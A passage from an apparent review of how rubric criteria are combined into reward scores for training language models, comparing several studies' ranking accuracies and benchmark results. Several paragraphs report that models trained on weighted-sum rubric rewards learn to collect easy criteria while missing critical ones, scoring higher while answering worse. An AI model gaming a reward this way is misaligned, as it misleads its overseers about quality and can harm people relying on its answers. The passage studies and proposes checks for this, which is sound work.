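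The graph also depends on someone's view of how the criteria relate. It can include a rule, for example, that kindness counts only in an honest reply. But Lv and colleagues' model doesn't cover criteria that can make up for one another, so it doesn't help when raters disagree about whether fairness compensates for overriding patients' wishes.

### Equal weights that count unequally

Judges can also distort a weighted sum by being more decisive about some criteria than others. A developer can score each criterion by the judge's confidence that an answer meets it, which allows finer distinctions than a yes or no. Suppose this score rises by 12 when a reply is kind, but by only 4 when it is honest and 4 when it is clear. With equal weights, a reply that is only kind gains 12 and one that is honest and clear but unkind gains 8, so the reply that meets fewer criteria wins. Fan, Wu and colleagues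 (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call the rise for each criterion its *reward gain*.

When Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores to give every criterion the same gain, the rankings got worse, even though they used the correct labels to do it. The share of response sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 percent on a harder one. Rescaling enlarges the judge's errors on criteria with small gains. In the example, an error of 2 points is a sixth of the gap between kind and unkind replies but half of the gap between honest and dishonest ones, so after rescaling it counts three times as much for honesty.

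Unequal gains can also help, if the better response happens to meet the criteria that the judge is most decisive about. Fan and colleagues therefore limit the gains instead of equalising them. For each question, they find a typical low score and a typical high score among the current responses and move any score outside that range to the nearest end. If no criterion can separate two replies by more than 5 points, the honest and clear reply in the example still gains 8 and the kind one gains only 5.

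Limiting the scores raised the share of correct rankings to 77.2 percent on the first dataset and 16.1 percent on the second. Replacing the judge, a small model called Mistral-7B, with the larger Qwen3.6-27B helped much more, giving 84.9 and 37.0 percent without the limits. However, the limits made a clear difference when Fan and colleagues trained a model on the rewards. The model scored 43.3 on the WritingBench benchmark before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores and 52.2 after training on the limited ones.

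They define the correct ranking by how many criteria each response meets. By that standard, an answer that fails only the safe-dose criterion ranks above one that fails two minor criteria, so the ranking tests can't detect the problem described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The definition also makes it hard to interpret their finding that a benchmark's official importance weights often lowered accuracy, because a ranking that gives extra credit for an important criterion can count as an error.

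Human graders could produce the same distortion. A rater who uses the whole scale for kindness and only the middle of it for honesty gives kindness more influence than the weights suggest. Limiting extreme scores might help too, but it would also moderate a very low honesty mark from a rater who may have found a serious lie.

### Why some studies find that the combining step hardly matters

Qian and colleagues kept the criteria and the judge's marks fixed and changed only the rule for combining the marks. They tried a weighted sum over a flat list, weights assigned branch by branch in a hierarchy, and a second weighting scheme for each. With one AI judge, the four rules picked the response labeled better in the benchmark 72.2 to 73.2 percent of the time, and with another judge 71.3 to 73.3 percent. They conclude that good criteria matter more than the combining rule.

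This is compatible with the medical results, because all four rules are ways of assigning weights. None of them requires criteria to be met jointly, so under each rule, meeting an easy criterion can make up for missing a critical one. Qian and colleagues also used the rules to grade existing responses, which no model had learned to write for that rubric. Padding that meets easy criteria while missing the main point may be rare in such responses, but training quickly makes it common. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps of training on the weighted sum.

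The apparent effect of the combining rule can also depend on how success is measured. The trained medical models in the table above differed less on HealthBench (32.0 to 35.0) than on appropriateness (25.3 to 36.8), so reporting only HealthBench scores would make the effect look small.

The gain from splitting an evaluation into separate criteria depends on the rubric and the baseline. Qian and colleagues used six benchmarks to compare judges that follow a rubric with a judge that simply picks the better of two responses.

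| Judge | Average accuracy over the six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 67.1% |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 67.1% |
| Rubric written after seeing the responses | 67.9% |
| Rubric from Qian and colleagues' method | 71.2% |

The averages are simple means of their reported accuracies. With a rubric written from the question alone, the judge was more accurate than without a rubric on three benchmarks and less accurate on the other three. Qian and colleagues' method was more accurate than using no rubric on all six, but it builds each rubric by searching through possible criteria and testing them on six sample responses. The judge without a rubric has no comparable step, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the judgment into criteria.

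Gunjal and colleagues' results have a similar complication, because much of the rubric's apparent benefit came from the reference answer used to write it. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained with a judge that had no rubric scored 23.9 percent, and one trained with a rubric based on a reference answer scored 35.9 percent. But when the judge without a rubric could compare each answer with the reference answer, the trained model scored 31.7 percent, almost the same as with a rubric written without the reference (32.0 percent).

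In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) make a different argument against implicit aggregation. When a judge gives one score for many criteria, the reward can't be traced to a particular criterion, so each one provides only a weak signal. Their method starts training with one criterion and adds the others one at a time, every 100 steps for creative writing. The judge compares the model's responses in pairs on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the win rates, with half the weight on the newest criterion.

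On FictionBench, a test of short fiction, the resulting model beat its untrained version in 73.9 percent of comparisons, against 57.5 percent for a model trained on one score for a fixed rubric. Three professional annotators also preferred its stories to the untrained model's 70.5 percent of the time. However, Motwani and colleagues both compared responses in pairs and added criteria one at a time, and in fiction most of the gain came from the pairwise comparison. Comparing pairs on the whole rubric reached 69.6 percent, while adding criteria one at a time and scoring each response separately reached 55.7 percent.

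On HealthBench, by contrast, adding criteria gradually and scoring responses separately improved the score by 13.4 percent, close to the full method's 14.6 percent and well above the 8.3 percent from using one overall score. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to the kind of criterion. It's easier to score consistently whether an answer lists a drug's side effects than whether a plot is clear, and judges can compare two plots more reliably than they can score one. So their evidence that a single score weakens the signal from each criterion comes mainly from medicine, where the criteria are easy to check.

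They also found that when they rewarded models on just one criterion, performance on it kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. They therefore add a new criterion at that point.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on the HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on, with opposite results. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani and colleagues report improvements of 25.4 percent for their method and 7.5 percent for one overall score. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, every rule for combining the medical rubric scores left the model scoring lower than before training. The training criteria probably explain part of the difference. Motwani and colleagues drew their 13 criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, so the reward and the test measured similar things. *Scoring Higher, Answering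 Worse* kept the physicians' agreed criteria out of training and used rubrics from another dataset.

Such a check needs criteria that people agree on. If the health service trained a system to write appointment plans against a rubric, the system could learn to collect easy points in the same way. But raters who disagree about fairness and patients' wishes couldn't supply agreed criteria to test it with. The health service could instead ask each rater for overall verdicts on plans from before and after training, and look for raters whose approval dropped while the rubric score rose.
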